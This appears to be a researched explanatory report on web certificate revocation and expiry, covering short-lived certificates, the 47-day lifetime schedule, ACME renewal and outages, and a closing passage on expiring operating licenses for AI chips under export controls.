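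McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that some of Rivest's objections applied only to particular settings, not to CRLs in general. They examined three settings and found that CRLs were the most efficient choice in some. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, give the example of a company's internal web server that checks many employees' certificates. One list covers them all, which is more efficient than having every employee fetch a proof. Browsers are in the opposite position, because there are many of them and each checks few certificates.

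According to Li and Feigenbaum, McDaniel and Rubin also disputed who bears the risk, arguing that a shopper who sends a credit card number to an impostor has limited liability, while the shop may lose its reputation. Li and Feigenbaum answered that online banking customers can lose much more than a card number, and that neither the shop nor the issuer can make a customer's browser check anything. Rivest's position is stronger for the web, except that browser makers usually decide for their users how recent the evidence must be.

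### An expiry date as a stored answer

In 2012, *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, described a working version of short-lived certificates for websites. A site would buy a year's service and receive a web address for downloading certificates that lasted four days. A program on its server would fetch a new one every day, so if a download failed, the previous day's certificate would still have a few days left, enough time to fix most faults. To withdraw trust, the issuer would stop supplying new certificates.

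The researchers chose four days because browsers stored an OCSP response for about that long on average. A short-lived certificate works like a stapled OCSP response that the browser requires. Either way, the issuer signs a statement with an end date, the server stores it, and the browser refuses the connection if it has expired. Like Must-Staple, short-lived certificates provide hard-fail checking without the usual side effects, because the browser never contacts the issuer and the server renews ahead of time.

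Markham (2014), in *Short-lived certs*, made the same comparison when Mozilla was planning its revocation strategy. He reasoned that a wrongly issued three-day certificate is about as risky as a one-year certificate for which the attacker has saved a three-day "good" response.

The two methods differ in other ways, as a comparison with Must-Staple shows. The table assumes that OCSP responses last seven days, that the long certificate lasts 200 days, and that clients have no other source of revocation news:

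| Situation | 200-day certificate with Must-Staple | Seven-day certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Clients that enforce it | only Firefox in the 2018 browser test | nearly all |
| Thief copies the key and the bank reports it | works until the last "good" response expires, at most seven days | works until the certificate expires, at most seven days |
| Thief copies the key and nobody notices | works for up to 200 days, because the responder gives anyone a fresh "good" response | works for up to seven days if each renewal uses a new key |
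| Attacker tricks an issuer into signing a new certificate | can leave out the extension | can ask for a longer lifetime |

The design by Topalovic and colleagues would not have gained the advantage in the third row, because their server program checked that each new certificate contained the same public key as the old one. A stolen key would therefore have kept working after each renewal.

The design addressed the fourth row with a modified version of Chromium, which remembered that a site used short-lived certificates and refused any longer-lived one for that site. An intruder who broke into the issuer once could then use only certificates that expired within days. But this protects only visitors whose browsers have already connected to the site, and it requires a change to the browser, which the rest of the design avoids.

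Expiry is also slightly weaker than a true hard-fail, because on many sites users can click through the browser's warning about an expired certificate. Browsers don't allow this on sites with an HSTS policy.

### The dispute over removing revocation

A short-lived certificate is most useful if the issuer can leave out the addresses for revocation checks, because browsers then have nothing to fetch. The CA/Browser Forum argued about this for more than a decade. In 2012, Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro objected that a key might leak soon after the certificate was issued. He argued that the vast majority of visitors would then correctly learn from OCSP that the certificate was revoked, since no attacker would be feeding them saved responses. In *Short Lived Certificates*, Langley (2012) asked in reply whether Hall meant a user whose traffic a thief was intercepting.

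Langley's question shows why the objection is weak. Refusing the certificate can help only visitors whose traffic a thief intercepts, since everyone else is talking to the real site. But the intercepted visitors are the ones likely to get a saved revocation response or none.

The argument continued in 2015, when Robin Alden of the issuer Comodo complained that critics treated revocation as worthless merely because it was imperfect. Smith (2015), in *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot*, called this a "terrible mischaracterization" of his position. The Forum settled the question in 2023, when the ballot that made OCSP optional also let issuers omit revocation for certificates lasting up to 10 days. The limit later fell to seven. Ristić's *Bulletproof TLS Guide* recommends that site operators consider short-lived certificates.

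### What a shorter lifetime gains and costs

Suppose no client checks for revocation. Let L be the certificate's lifetime, and let the operator replace the certificate and its key after a share r of that lifetime. A thief copies the key at a random moment, t days after the operator installed it, and does not get the next one. The certificate has L − t days left. Since t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to rL, it averages rL/2, and the key stays usable for an average of

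L − rL/2 = L(1 − r/2)

If the operator renews a 90-day certificate after two thirds of its lifetime, a thief can use a stolen key for 90 × (1 − 1/3) = 60 days on average, with a minimum of 30 days and a maximum of 90. For a 160-hour certificate renewed at the halfway point, the average is 120 hours, or five days.

A shorter lifetime means more work for the issuer. If 100 million sites each need a new certificate every 60 days, the issuer has to sign about 19 a second. At every 80 hours the rate is almost 350 a second. The table uses renewal at two thirds of the lifetime except in the last row:

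| Lifetime | Time between renewals | Average time a stolen key works | New certificates a second for 100 million sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 days | 265 days | 4 |
| 200 days | 133 days | 133 days | 9 |
| 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 19 |
| 47 days | 31 days | 31 days | 37 |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 120 hours | 347 |

When r is two thirds, the average exposure equals the time between renewals. If r stays the same, halving the exposure doubles the load. The last rate is close to the 330 or so signatures a second that an OCSP service for 100 million certificates needs, so six-day certificates without revocation addresses need roughly as many signatures as the service they replace.

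Each new certificate also has to go into the public certificate logs, and the issuer may have to check the domain again. *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) reported that many logs were already struggling with the load before lifetimes fell, and that three had malfunctioned and shut down in a single month.

Renewing earlier lengthens the exposure, because the certificate in use then has more of its lifetime left on average. If the operator renewed the 90-day certificate at the halfway point, the average exposure would rise from 60 to 67.5 days. Earlier renewal also gives the operator more time to fix a failed renewal before the certificate expires.

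Shorter lifetimes help least where revocation already works. The bank's first customer had an exposure window of twelve days. If the bank had used 90-day certificates and renewed them after 60 days, the stolen certificate would have had at least 30 days left, and her window would still have been twelve days. Only a lifetime of a few days would have shortened it. Any reduction in lifetime would have helped the other customer, whose browser never received notice of the revocation.

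Short lifetimes also shrink CRLs, because a revoked certificate needs to stay on the list only until it expires. If an issuer revokes 1,000 certificates a day with an average of 200 days left, its list settles at about 200,000 entries. With an average of 25 days left, it settles at about 25,000. The difference can be large in practice because certificates are often revoked soon after issuance and then stay on the list for nearly their whole lifetime. Topalovic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 30 percent of revocations came within two days of issuance.

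### Certificates that outlive the facts

Many certificates need to be revoked because the facts they certify have changed, even though nobody has stolen a key. Ma, in *Short-lived Certificates Reduce the Risk of Website Impersonation*, compares this with buying a house, where the new owner changes the locks. When a domain changes owners, the previous owner's key often still works.

Expiry suits these cases because a hosting company that has lost a customer, or a previous owner who has sold a domain, can no longer pass the domain check and so can't renew. The counts for all causes in Ma and colleagues' 2023 study add up to about 9,200 newly affected domains a day. Multiplying that by the average time left on a certificate gives a rough estimate of how many domains are exposed at any moment: about 2.4 million with 398-day certificates, 550,000 with 90-day, 290,000 with 47-day and 46,000 with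 160-hour certificates.

The estimate assumes that the daily number stays constant and that holders renew on the schedule in the table. It probably overstates the exposure that remains with short lifetimes, because a domain often changes hands some time after the old registration lapses, and a short-lived certificate would have expired by then.

A certificate can also be out of date when the issuer signs it, because issuers may reuse an earlier domain check. Until 2026, that check could be up to 398 days old. A previous owner could therefore have obtained a new 398-day certificate more than a year after last proving control of the domain, and it would have expired up to 796 days after the check. The rules now shorten both the reuse period and the certificate lifetime for this reason.

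### The schedule to 47 days

The CA/Browser Forum's first Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last 60 months, later reduced to 39. Its *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the limit to 825 days. Two years later, supporters of a ballot for annual renewal argued that some issuers had repeatedly backdated certificates to avoid rules that took effect on a certain date, and that certificates that expired sooner would limit the damage (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). Issuers rejected the shorter lifetimes, but Ristić recounts that Apple imposed a limit of 398 days in 2020. This resembles what Rivest had wanted, since the accepting side set the recency requirement, although Apple chose it for everyone who used its devices.

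The next reduction went through the Forum. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed it, and the issuer Sectigo, Google's Chrome team and Mozilla endorsed it. Google had talked for years about a limit of 90 days, so Apple's proposal of 47 days surprised most people. Ristić explains that 47 days allows monthly renewal with some days to spare for problems.

*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates for newly issued certificates:

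| Issued from | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

By the last date, issuers will also have to repeat the domain check if the previous one is more than 10 days old. A certificate will then expire at most 57 days after the domain check it relies on, down from 796 days.

Twenty-five issuers voted for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), none voted against it and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favor. The change took effect on 16 May 2025, according to *Results of Review Period* (Zacharopoulos, 2025).

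The sponsors mainly argued that a certificate describes the facts on the day the issuer signs it and becomes less reliable over time. Frequent renewal also limits how long an issuer's mistakes stay in circulation and helps the web abandon a broken cryptographic algorithm quickly. The sponsors considered revocation a useful complement but insufficient on its own, because it requires several parties to act and often at least one doesn't. By contrast, they called clients' enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

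Supporters of shorter lifetimes also argued that operators should already be able to replace a certificate within a day, because the rules have always required issuers to revoke some certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert's experience in 2024 shows that many operators can't. The argument is therefore poor evidence that shorter lifetimes will be easy to adopt. It is still a fair reason to adopt them, because an operator whose software renews certificates every month has most of what it needs to replace one overnight.

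Objections to short lifetimes have mostly concerned the effect on operators. The blog post *Short-Lived Certificates Won’t Fix Security*, whose author's company sells certificate management software, distinguishes low-frequency from high-frequency renewal and calls high-frequency renewal a frightening prospect for administrators. Software that works once a year with someone watching may not be reliable enough to run unattended every few days.

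Ristić supported the direction of the change but listed practical obstacles. Support for ACME, the protocol by which a server requests and renews certificates automatically, was poor in April 2025. His own company needed some effort to set it up even on Apache, which has built-in support. Some old equipment would need replacement or a newer server in front of it. He expected some companies to stop using public certificates for internal systems and issue their own private ones, which the new limits don't cover.

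The sponsors accepted that they could not foresee every problem, and spread the reductions over several years so that the Forum could change course. The first reduction, from 398 to 200 days, tested operators' automation much less than the later ones will, because operators can still renew certificates by hand about twice a year.

### Let's Encrypt's 45-day and six-day certificates

Let's Encrypt has used 90-day certificates since 2015. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose a period short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people who still had to renew by hand. It plans to reach 45 days about a year before the Forum's deadline:

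| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | operators can opt in to 45-day certificates |
| 10 February 2027 | default lifetime falls to 64 days, and domain checks remain usable for 10 days |
| 16 February 2028 | default lifetime falls to 45 days, and domain checks remain usable for seven hours |

These dates come from Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, which recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime. Scripts that renew every 60 days will have to be changed, because a 45-day certificate will have expired by then. Frequent domain checks are also a burden, since most need software with access to the operator's web server or domain records. Let's Encrypt has therefore been working on a check that uses one permanent entry in the domain's public records.

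Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours (six days and 16 hours). Aas (2025), in *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, said that these would contain neither an OCSP nor a CRL address. He justified the short lifetime by the unreliability of revocation, not by the privacy and cost concerns that led Let's Encrypt to close its OCSP service. The certificates became generally available in January 2026.

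A server can also obtain a six-day certificate for its IP address. Let's Encrypt issues these certificates only with the short lifetime because IP addresses change hands more often than domain names.

Few operators seem to have switched to six-day certificates. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes the short lifetime as optional, with no plan to make it the default, partly because many operators haven't fully automated renewal. In July 2026, six months after the launch, the vast majority of the certificates that Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days, though it gives no percentage. Low uptake is understandable because visitors see no difference, and an operator who renews at the halfway point has only 80 hours to fix a failed renewal.

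### Where a new certificate doesn't help

Expiry stops someone who has stolen a certificate's private key only if the next certificate uses a new key. In *Changing of the Guards*, Bruhner, Linnarsson and colleagues measured how often operators change keys, using scans of the internet every two weeks from October 2013 to July 2020. They counted one certificate as replacing another if both appeared at the same address for a matching name and the new one expired later. Excluding self-signed certificates, they found about 109 million replacements.

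Customers of Sectigo, GlobalSign and GoDaddy kept the old key in more than 65 percent of certificate replacements. Let's Encrypt's customers did so in 14 percent, and customers of Google, Amazon and Microsoft typically changed keys. Automation doesn't guarantee a new key, however. Some Let's Encrypt customers kept one key through a long series of 90-day certificates, which was as useful to someone who stole the key as a single certificate lasting years.

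The study also suggests why operators reuse keys. Customers of the three issuers with the most reuse had fewer gaps between one certificate expiring and the next one starting when they kept the same key. This is only a correlation, but changing the key adds a step that can go wrong.

Renewing certificates does not shut out an intruder who still has access to the bank's server, because they can copy each new key. Nor does it shut out one who controls the bank's domain name, because they can pass the domain check and request certificates for their own key. Frequent domain checks help only after the bank has regained control of the name, when they stop the intruder from using an old check to get another certificate.

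The issuer also has to refuse the renewal when it should. In the design by Topalovic and colleagues, a site's daily downloads continue until somebody tells the issuer to remove its entry. Today's issuers refuse only keys they know to be compromised, so if nobody has reported the bank's stolen key, the issuer will sign a new certificate for it.

A certificate can also affect connections after it expires, because a browser that has already visited a server can resume the connection with a shared secret, without checking the certificate again. Chuat and colleagues warn that this may undermine the benefit of short lifetimes. For example, a thief who impersonated a bank on the last day a certificate was valid might resume the connection with the same customer the next day. To enforce the certificate's end date, browsers also have to limit how long they can resume old connections.

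Chuat and colleagues also considered lifetimes as short as a few minutes, which would overburden issuers if they had to sign every credential. In their preferred designs, the domain owner signs short-lived credentials for its own servers with the private key for its ordinary certificate. That key can then stay on a well-protected machine, and an intruder on a web server gets only a key that soon expires. Mozilla, Cloudflare and Facebook announced plans in 2019 to support one such design, called delegated credentials. Delegated credentials require new browser software, whereas ordinary short-lived certificates work in existing browsers.

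### Signatures that have to last

A website proves its identity during a live connection, so it no longer needs its old certificate once it has a new one. But a signature on software or a document may have to remain checkable for years. As APNIC explains, such a signature lets anyone verify who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since.

Suppose a developer signs an installer on 1 March with a certificate that expires on 1 June, and a customer downloads the installer two years later. Her computer should check whether the certificate was valid on 1 March. If it required a currently valid certificate, as it would for a live connection, it would reject good software. An independent service has to sign a timestamp to prove the signing date, because a thief with the developer's old key could sign malicious software today and backdate the signature.

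Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, combines timestamps with certificates that last ten minutes. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one for email or code hosting, and a program on her computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's issuer signs a certificate that links the public key to the account. The program signs the installer, obtains independent evidence of the time and discards the private key. Years later, the customer's software checks that the signature was made during those ten minutes.

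This leaves almost no key to steal, but an intruder who takes over the developer's account can get a new certificate, much as a DNS hijacker can for a website. Expiry also doesn't invalidate existing signatures. If the intruder signs a malicious installer within the ten minutes, the signature will pass the check indefinitely unless something other than expiry makes the customer's software reject it. Stored software therefore still needs some form of revocation, however short its certificate lifetimes are.

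The same limitation applies to conventional certificates for signing software, which last much longer. The CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records that seven of nine issuers voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of these certificates. The reduction limits how long a thief can keep making new signatures, but signatures already timestamped remain valid.

Revocation records for stored signatures also have to outlast the certificates. If a thief took the developer's key on 10 April, a computer should accept installers with earlier timestamps and refuse later ones, even after the certificate has expired. Li and Feigenbaum proposed keeping revoked certificates on the list, with the date of revocation, so that anyone could check whether a certificate was valid at a given time. They had in mind insurers who might ask a customer to prove that she had checked properly before a fraudulent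 purchase. If issuers deleted these entries soon after expiry, as most do for websites, nobody could tell which old software signatures to trust.

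## Renewing on time and surviving a missed renewal

The certificate for bank.example expires on 17 December even if nobody steals its key. After that, visitors see a browser warning instead of the bank's site unless staff have installed a new certificate. With 47-day certificates, this deadline will come every few weeks, and many organizations already miss it. DigiCert (2026) reports that more than a third of the organizations it surveyed had an outage from an expired certificate in the past year, and nearly a quarter put the cost of their worst certificate incident above $250,000. DigiCert sells tools for managing certificates, so it benefits from high figures.

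### How a server renews its own certificate

Automated renewal usually relies on ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), a protocol that Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues set out in *RFC 8555* (2019). At bank.example, a renewal takes these steps:

1. A renewal program on the bank's server sends the issuer an order for bank.example, signed with the key of the bank's account.
2. For the domain check, the issuer returns a random value, and the program puts it on the website or in the domain's public records.
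3. The issuer looks for the value from several places on the internet.
4. The program creates a new key pair and sends the public key, and the issuer signs the certificate.
5. The program installs the certificate on the web server.

Once renewal works, people stop paying attention to it, and a failure can go unnoticed. An incident report on Bugzilla (2026), Mozilla's public bug tracker, describes six test websites with 30-day certificates. The last renewal succeeded on 9 May. Around ten days later, a new version of a tool the sites used for renewal came out with different commands, and the sites' system installed it automatically. Later renewals failed, and all six certificates expired on 8 June. An outside monitor was watching the sites, but it was set to ignore certificate errors. Staff found the problem 23 days later, during a routine check.

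### The issuer's signal to renew early

Renewal programs have traditionally renewed certificates at a fixed interval, a fixed number of days before expiry, or after a fixed share of the lifetime. Gable notes in *RFC 9773* that the first two methods make it hard for issuers to change certificate lifetimes. Shopify, which hosts online shops, used to renew its customers' certificates 30 days before they expired. That suited 90-day certificates, but a 45-day certificate would have been renewed after only 15 days, and a 160-hour certificate would always have been overdue. Silverman (2026), an engineer at Shopify, adds that the old system did not account for revocations.

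Gable's standard, ACME Renewal Information (ARI), lets the issuer suggest when to renew a certificate. The renewal program looks up a particular certificate and receives a start and an end time, sometimes with a link to an explanation. It then picks a random time between them to renew. The issuer also specifies when the program should check again, and can move the suggested period in the meantime. If the issuer moves the period into the past, the program renews at its next check.

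ARI gives issuers a way to meet the 24-hour revocation deadline without taking sites offline. In Gable's example, an issuer reserves twelve hours to investigate, six for renewal programs to pick up the new dates and six for them to renew. Each order for a new certificate can name the one it replaces, so the issuer knows when it can safely revoke the old one. In 2020, Let's Encrypt left many faulty certificates unrevoked because websites were still using them, and ARI is meant to reduce the number of such cases.

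In May 2026, Let's Encrypt used ARI to signal affected renewal programs to renew at once. The certificates linking its new roots to its older, more widely trusted ones lacked a field that the rules require. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the websites' own certificates complied with the rules and stayed valid, but some might no longer have connected to the older roots.

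Operators receive the signal only if their software checks for it. Before HARICA's mass revocation in July 2026, administrators at Czech institutions had to learn from CESNET's notice *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that they should renew their certificates. CESNET advised them to set up ACME if they had not done so.

### How long an outage a site can survive

The renewal margin is the time between the first attempt to renew a certificate and its expiry. If the operator renews after a share r of the lifetime L, the margin is L(1 − r). Certbot, a widely used renewal program, starts when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to the EFF, the digital rights group that develops it. The margins are then:

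| Lifetime | Renewal after | Margin | Share of the margin that a ten-hour outage uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 133 days | 67 days | 0.6% |
| 90 days | 60 days | 30 days | 1.4% |
| 45 days | 30 days | 15 days | 2.8% |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours | 12.5% |

An issuer can therefore be unavailable for almost 30 days before the first properly managed 90-day certificate expires, and for a little over three days before the first 160-hour one does. Recent outages have been much shorter:

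| Issuer and date | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services, 17 February 2026 | 9 hours 46 minutes | the installation of a fix, during which issuance had to stop |
| Let's Encrypt, 21 July 2025 | 7 hours 47 minutes | a faulty upgrade of its internal name servers |
| Let's Encrypt, 8 May 2026 | 2 hours 26 minutes | a deliberate halt over the missing field |
| Let's Encrypt, 16 December 2025 | 45 minutes | a network change that brought down database systems |

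The first figure comes from Google Trust Services (2026) and slightly overstates the halt, because issuance began to stop only about an hour after the incident opened. The others come from Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* and *2025.12.16 ACME API Outage* (both 2025) and, for May 2026, from the status messages copied in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt Outage History*. Pingoru counts the May halt as an outage of more than five days. Let's Encrypt kept the incident open that long, but its messages show that it was issuing certificates again the same evening.

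A real five-day outage would have been serious for short-lived certificates. Suppose that operators renew every T hours, with renewals spread evenly, and that the margin is M. When the outage begins, the time left on their certificates ranges evenly from M to M + T. After an outage of D hours, where D lies between M and M + T, the share of certificates that have expired is

(D − M) / T

For 160-hour certificates, M and T are both 80 hours, so a 120-hour outage would take half the sites offline. With 90-day certificates, the same outage would take no sites offline, and an outage would have to last 60 days to take down half.

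A short-lived certificate's margin is smaller in practice for two reasons. First, Let's Encrypt's *Integration Guide* suggests retrying a failed renewal after one minute, then after ten, then after 100, and then once a day. A program that first tried at the start of the July 2025 outage would have failed four times in under two hours and then waited until the next day. The outage lasted less than eight hours, but the program would have lost nearly 26 of its 80 hours unless an administrator had triggered an earlier attempt. Second, Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, counts about thirty daily chances to renew a 90-day certificate and only about three for a six-day one. He thinks operators of six-day certificates will need staff on weekend shifts.

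During an outage in July 2025, Let's Encrypt restored part of its service after about two and a half hours, but only for customers with a recent domain check that it could reuse. It currently reuses checks for up to 30 days. Once that limit falls to seven hours in 2028, few customers will have a usable check when an outage begins.

These incidents cover two issuers over less than two years, so a longer outage remains possible. An issuer may also shut down permanently, as DigiNotar did within weeks of its 2011 break-in becoming public.

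### Clients with the wrong time

Clients check expiry against their own clocks, so a client whose clock is fast treats certificates as expired too early. This does no harm as long as the error is smaller than the renewal margin, since a well-run site will already have replaced its certificate. A clock can therefore be up to 30 days fast without causing problems for sites with 90-day certificates, but only 80 hours fast for sites with 160-hour ones.

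Slow clocks cause trouble sooner, because a client also refuses a certificate whose start date appears to be in the future. Issuers allow for small errors by dating certificates slightly early. The certificate printed in Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* starts 58 minutes before the public logs recorded it. A client whose clock is 24 hours slow would refuse such a certificate for its first 23 hours. If the site changes certificates every 80 hours, the client is locked out 29 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent if the site changes them every 60 days. An operator can prevent this by fetching the new certificate on time but installing it a day later, while the old one is still valid. Ristić used to worry about wrong clocks, but says nobody has complained about them in the last couple of years.

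A wrong clock on the server's side can also stop ARI from working. If the issuer moves the renewal period into the past, a renewal program whose clock is far enough behind may treat that period as still in the future and wait.

An attacker who can change a client's clock can make it accept an expired certificate. Many small devices lose the time when they lose power, then ask a time server for it over an unprotected connection. Suppose a payment terminal that connects to bank.example restarts in January 2027. A thief on its network could impersonate the time server and report that it is November 2026. The stolen certificate, which expired on 17 December, would then pass the date check. Shorter lifetimes don't prevent this, since the thief can choose any date on which the certificate was valid. The thief could also send a date far in the future, which would make the terminal refuse every site.

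The terminal can't solve this by contacting the time server over https, because it needs the time to check the server's certificate. Manufacturers have several remedies:

- A clock with its own battery keeps time without power, although batteries run down and clocks drift.
- The device can store the latest time it has seen, or the date of its firmware, and refuse to go back beyond it. This limits how far an attacker can turn the clock back.
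- The device can send a nonce to a time server whose public key the manufacturer has built in, and accept only a signed answer that contains the nonce. An attacker can't forge or replay the answer but can block it, so the manufacturer must again choose between soft-fail and hard-fail.

### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

To protect users from malicious add-ons, Firefox loads only those that Mozilla has signed. Nearly all the signatures depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired on 4 May 2019. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) write in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of users. Mooney writes in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons.

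Computerworld reported that Mozilla had neglected to renew the certificate. According to Saint-Andre and Miller, however, Mozilla knew when it would expire and had already generated a replacement, but did not foresee what would happen to add-ons that people had already installed. Firefox checked whether each signature was valid on the current date, as it would for a live connection, rather than on the date of signing.

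The failure spread gradually because each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times. Mozilla's accounts differ on the time of expiry. Mooney gives midnight UTC, while *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) gives just after 1 a.m. Midnight is more likely, since a user had already reported the problem at 00:49 in a thread copied in Ubuntu's *All plugins disabled due to expired cert*. The same user mentioned reports that people whose clocks were a day fast had lost their add-ons early. Turning a computer's clock back let users install add-ons again but didn't repair those already installed.

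Mozilla noticed the problem at about 1 a.m. UTC and, according to BTW Media, sent out a first fix nearly nine hours later. It delivered the fix through Studies, a system that normally sends experiments to small groups of users. Studies did not reach everyone, so Mozilla released new versions of Firefox on 5 and 7 May. Some people had turned on data collection just to get the first fix, and Mozilla promised to delete what it had collected from them. Mozilla also published separate fixes for older versions of Firefox, which users had to install themselves.

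### Cisco routers and Chromecasts

Cisco's vEdge routers connect a company's offices to each other and use a certificate to identify themselves to a central controller. On 9 May 2023, a certificate that several models needed for this expired. Routers already connected could keep carrying traffic for a time, but any that restarted or lost their connection could not reconnect. Cisco told customers not to restart their routers and released corrected software within days. Customers then had to install it on every affected router, including any that had lost contact with the controller that managed them.

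On 9 March 2025, phones began to reject second-generation Chromecasts, small devices that play video from a phone on a television. Apps could no longer confirm that a Chromecast was genuine because the devices' ten-year-old intermediate certificate had expired. Google began distributing a fix later that week. It asked owners not to reset their devices in the meantime, because setting up a Chromecast required the same check.

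In both cases, the manufacturer had chosen the end date years earlier. The usual fixes, restarting or resetting the device, made things worse because they discarded a working state that the device could not rebuild without a valid certificate.

### Secure Boot, June 2026

Secure Boot is a check that a computer's firmware makes before the operating system starts. The firmware stores certificates for the keys it trusts and refuses startup software that they don't cover. Most PCs have relied on certificates that Microsoft created in 2011. Two of them expired in June 2026, and a third, which covers the Windows startup software, expires in October.

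Microsoft told customers beforehand that computers without the replacement certificates, created in 2023, would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. PC firmware generally ignores the end dates in these certificates when it checks startup software. This makes sense because anyone with access to the setup menu can change a PC's clock, a flat battery can reset it, and a computer that refused to start could not download a new certificate.

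The end date does restrict what Microsoft can sign. Computers with only the 2011 certificates can't receive new startup protections, such as software signed under the 2023 certificates or updates to the list of startup software the firmware must refuse. As a result, they become less secure over time without visibly failing.

When firmware ignores end dates, expiry also doesn't withdraw trust. If somebody stole the private key for one of the 2011 certificates, firmware that still trusted the certificate would accept malicious startup software signed with that key, even after the certificate expired. Only revocation would help, either by updating the list of refused software or by removing the certificate. In Firefox, expiry withdrew trust from everyone's add-ons at once. That was useless on that day, but it is what a system built on expiry is supposed to do.

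### Preparing for a renewal that fails

Besides starting early, large operators should spread out their renewals. Let's Encrypt recommends that anyone with more than 10,000 domain names renew in small runs, so that an outage or a local fault affects only a few certificates. Shopify used to add a random delay of up to 72 hours to each renewal, but Silverman says bursts could still occur. Shopify now uses the times that ARI suggests. Spreading renewals also helps the issuer. If 100 million sites used 160-hour certificates, about 12 million renewals would come due during an outage as long as Google's in February 2026, and the issuer would have to process them on top of its normal load.

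A server also has to keep its certificate and key in persistent storage. Some systems instead request a new certificate whenever they start a new copy of the web server, so an issuer outage stops new copies from starting, even if the previous certificate still has weeks left.

A second issuer protects against the loss of the first if the operator prepares for the switch. The renewal program needs an account with both issuers, and if the domain's CAA records name the permitted issuers, they must include both. The two issuers may still depend on the same services. Google Trust Services lists a disruption in November 2023 caused by an outside fault that affected the submission of certificates to the public logs. The fault could also have affected another issuer that used the same logs. A second issuer would not have helped the six test websites, because their own renewal software was broken.

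Devices and installed software also need a way to receive a new certificate after the old one has expired. The update channel should rely on a separate key, and someone should test it with the device's clock set past the expiry date. ZDNet's *Mozilla to track infrastructure time-bombs in wake of recent Firefox armagadd-on* reports that, after an expired certificate disabled Firefox add-ons in 2019, Mozilla planned an inventory of everything in Firefox that could fail on a fixed date and a faster way to send updates. The update channel also needs strong protection, because anyone who controls it can restore trust that the issuer meant to let expire.

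## Giving an AI chip a license that expires

In 2019, an expired certificate disabled Firefox add-ons for millions of people. Some researchers want to use expiry deliberately on AI chips, the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Under these proposals, a chip would need a signed permission to run, called an operating license, and would stop when the license expired unless an authority renewed it. This method is called offline licensing.

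A government has little control over a chip once the maker has sold it, but it might want the chip to stop working if somebody steals it or a buyer passes it on in breach of export rules. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that some buyers get around the rules by shipping chips through third countries.

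Governments that agree to limit AI development could face a similar problem. One of them might report some of its chips lost and move them to a hidden data center. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this the "missing chips problem". If those chips need licenses, the other governments can ask for proof that nobody has renewed the licenses. This is hard to prove because it requires evidence about every device that holds the signing key.

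### Why a stop order can fail

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote off switch for AI chips as unreliable. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a stop order, in the simplest case by unplugging the network cable. The authority also may not know where to send the order.

A license avoids this problem because the chip stops working if no renewal arrives. Blocking traffic doesn't help the owner, and they can't forge a license without the authority's private key. Petrie and colleagues therefore regard refusing to renew a license as the only reliable remote off switch.

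A thief can block a browser's OCSP request in much the same way. But the bank's customer wants the check to work, so she installs updates, and her laptop picks up new revocations at home. A chip's owner may want the check to fail and can keep the chip offline for years, so a list of revoked chips sent in advance, as Firefox sends revoked certificates, might never reach it.

The owner can also take the chip apart and attack the circuits that check the license, so a licensed chip, unlike a browser, has to be secure against its own user. It also has to hard-fail, which means honest owners can't use their chips if a renewal goes wrong.

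### A license measured in clock cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes the simplest version, which a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. The license is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains one chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last nearly eight days if the chip ran at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

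The chip uses the license as follows:

1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for an unused license. The owner can store several there so that work isn't interrupted.
2. It checks that the license has its own identity number, a license number higher than any it has used before, and a sensible allowance. It also checks the regulator's signature against a public key in the firmware.
3. It records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
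4. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

The owner can request licenses by sending the regulator a list of chip numbers, even by email, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

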